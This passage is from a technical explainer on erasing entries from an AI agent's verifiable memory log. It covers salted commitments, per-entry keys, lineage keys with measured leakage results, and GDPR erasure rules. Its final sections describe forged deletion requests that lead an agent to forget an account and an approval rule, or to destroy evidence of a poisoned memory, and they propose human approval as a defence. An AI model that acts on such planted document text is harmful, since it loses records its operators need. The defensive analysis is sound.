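Here m is the text and s is a salt, 32 random bytes chosen for this entry alone. The Merkle tree covers c and the entry's metadata. To prove what the entry contained, the firm reveals m and s, and the accountant recomputes c. To delete the entry, the firm destroys m and s. Since c stays the same, every root and proof remains valid, but nobody can use the log to recover the text.

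If the text were hashed without a salt, an attacker could guess it. Suppose the note consists of "Driver's mobile:", a known prefix and seven unknown digits. A computer that tries a million hashes per second would find the match among the ten million possibilities in at most ten seconds. If the hash included a salt that has since been destroyed, the attacker would have to try each number with up to 2²⁵⁶ salts. Storing the salt in the log next to c would remove this protection, because the attacker could include it in each guess.

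The firm can instead encrypt each entry under a separate key and destroy that key on request. This also makes copies of the entry unreadable in backups that the firm can't easily edit. Both methods fail if a copy of the salt or key survives, so the firm has to keep salts and keys out of ordinary backups. It then risks losing the whole memory if the key store fails.

After a deletion by either method, the accountant can confirm that there was an entry at that position on day 16, but the firm can no longer prove what the entry contained.

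### Copies the agent has made

Destroying the encryption key for an entry that contains a driver's number makes that entry unreadable, but the number remains in that evening's summary. Ding and colleagues describe deletion as a cascade because a fact may also be in raw logs, embeddings, cached prompts and learned procedures.

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured how much survives deletion. They planted 71 secrets, such as a new door code, in ten long conversations and had an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write the memory. After the system had "forgotten" the messages containing the secrets, the researchers played an attacker with access to every file and all current keys. They counted a secret as recovered if they could read it, read its topic in a derived memory, or identify it from an embedding.

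| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each entry | 67 |
| Lineage keys, counting only the three likeliest parents | 13 |
| Lineage keys, counting everything in the context as a parent | 0 |

Separate keys gave almost no protection, because the model had copied 60 of the secrets word for word into its own notes. Embeddings also leaked secrets. In a smaller run with 35 secrets and ordinary deletion, an attacker who knew the sentence's template used only the vectors left in the index to pick the right secret from 100 candidates in 26 cases.

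Lineage keys are the basis of their system, Linera. It computes the key of a derived memory d from the keys of its parents:

k(d) = HKDF(k(p₁) ‖ … ‖ k(pₘ) ‖ F(S, d))

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and F computes a value for each entry from a secret S. A message from the user has no parents, so its key is just F's output. If nobody can compute the key of the driver's message, nobody can compute the keys of the summary or anything derived from it. Those entries become unreadable, even in old backups, and the harness doesn't have to find them.

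The harness therefore must be able to delete one of F's outputs and keep the rest. F uses a tree of secret seeds, where hashing each seed yields two more. With four entries, the root yields seeds 0 and 1, seed 0 yields 00 and 01, and seed 1 yields 10 and 11. To forget entry 01, the harness saves seeds 00 and 1 and destroys the root, 0 and 01. It can still compute 10 and 11 from seed 1, but it can't recover 01 because the hashes can't be reversed. The real system has room for 2³² entries, and each deletion adds at most 32 seeds of 40 bytes each.

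This requires counting everything in the context as a parent, so harmless memories also become unreadable. If the firm forgets a random share p of all messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

If 1% of messages are forgotten, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the main test, summaries of whole sessions drew on an average of 181.5 messages, including those behind earlier summaries, and forgetting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When the model instead extracted facts from four messages at a time, only 3.8% were erased, and its answers were better even before anything was deleted. The quality of its answers also recovered when the model rewrote the lost summaries from the surviving messages.

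Ameur and colleagues also tested Mem0's own deletion. It removed every visible memory of three secrets, but all three were still on disk because Mem0's history database keeps the text of deleted memories. With Linera added, none of the secrets remained on disk, but only one of 11 memories survived.

### What key destruction leaves behind

Linera stores its lineage graph unencrypted, so an attacker can see that an entry once existed, when the harness created it, how large it was and how many memories came from it. In a small log, this may show that the firm deleted something minutes after a particular delivery. Any names or phone numbers in an entry's metadata would also remain, so they belong in the encrypted part.

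Linera can't erase a fact the driver repeated in another message, or a copy somebody made before the request. Ameur and colleagues claim that an operator can show that no key to the forgotten data exists anywhere. That seems too strong, because their proof assumes the attacker never obtained an earlier copy of S, which no operator can prove.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent on which its use depended. The right has exceptions, for example when another law requires the organisation to keep the data or when it needs the data for legal claims. An accounting rule might let the firm keep its record of the payment on day 30, but it would hardly justify keeping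 a driver's mobile number.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, applied this law to blockchains in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), published in final form on 7 July 2026. The EDPB took comments on a draft (2025) until June 2025, and respondents repeatedly raised concerns about erasure and immutability, according to its consultation report (2026). Parts of the final version don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, which is closer to the firm's log, but the EDPB says its safeguards could be useful there too.

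The EDPB rejects technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying. If nobody planned for erasure, it warns, the only remedy may be to delete the whole blockchain. It discusses the three techniques described above:

- **Encryption.** Encrypted personal data is still personal data. Destroying the key makes it unintelligible only until someone breaks the algorithm, and only if nobody has leaked the key.
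- **Hashing.** A hash of personal data is also personal data. An unsalted hash generally isn't enough protection on a public blockchain. With a salted one, destroying the salt should break the link to the person.
- **Commitments.** If a commitment is "perfectly hiding", it becomes useless once the firm deletes the data and the random value.

"Perfectly hiding" means every possible phone number could have produced the same commitment, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the right one. A salted SHA-256 hash doesn't quite meet that standard, but it is safe against any realistic attacker.

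The guidelines allow keyed hashes where an organisation has to put something on a chain, but elsewhere advise against recording hashed personal data there at all. So the cautious choice for the firm is to keep even the salted hashes on its own systems and send only Merkle roots outside. It should also delete the encrypted text wherever it can, and rely on key destruction for the copies it can't reach.

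The EDPB treats corrections more leniently. In some cases, a later entry that cancels the earlier one is enough, which is how supersession works.

### Deletion as an attack

A forged deletion request can do more damage than a forged undo request because the firm can't recover an entry after destroying its key. The letter could ask the agent to forget account A and the approval rule, supposedly for privacy reasons. Lineage keys increase the damage. In one of Ameur and colleagues' runs, forgetting a single message erased 58 derived memories on average and 234 in the worst case. Their proofs cover secrecy and the integrity of the lineage, but not the loss of memories the firm still needs.

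A forger could also use a privacy request to destroy evidence. After the payment, the forger might write that the letter contains personal details and ask the firm to erase it. The exception for legal claims could let the firm keep the letter, but only if a person reviews the request before the harness carries it out.

Text in a document should never be able to trigger a deletion. The harness can hide an entry as soon as a request arrives, then have a person confirm who made the request and approve it, as with an undo. The wait has to be short because the law requires deletion without undue delay. The signed tombstone should record the time, the approver and a general reason, but not the deleted text. The reason can be "removed the driver's number", for example, but including the number itself would put it back in the log.

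This caution has to be balanced against advice to keep less data. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory when it is no longer needed, partly so that agents don't reuse tool outputs from earlier sessions. A rule that purged, after 14 days, any note based on outside documents would have removed the note about account B by day 23. If the harness had then restored account A to the current view, the payment on day 30 would have gone to the right account.

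The same purge would have destroyed the firm's record of how account B got into the agent's memory. To keep that record, the harness could move old notes to where the agent can't read them and encrypt them under a key that only an investigator can use. The firm would destroy the key once the period for disputing a payment has passed.
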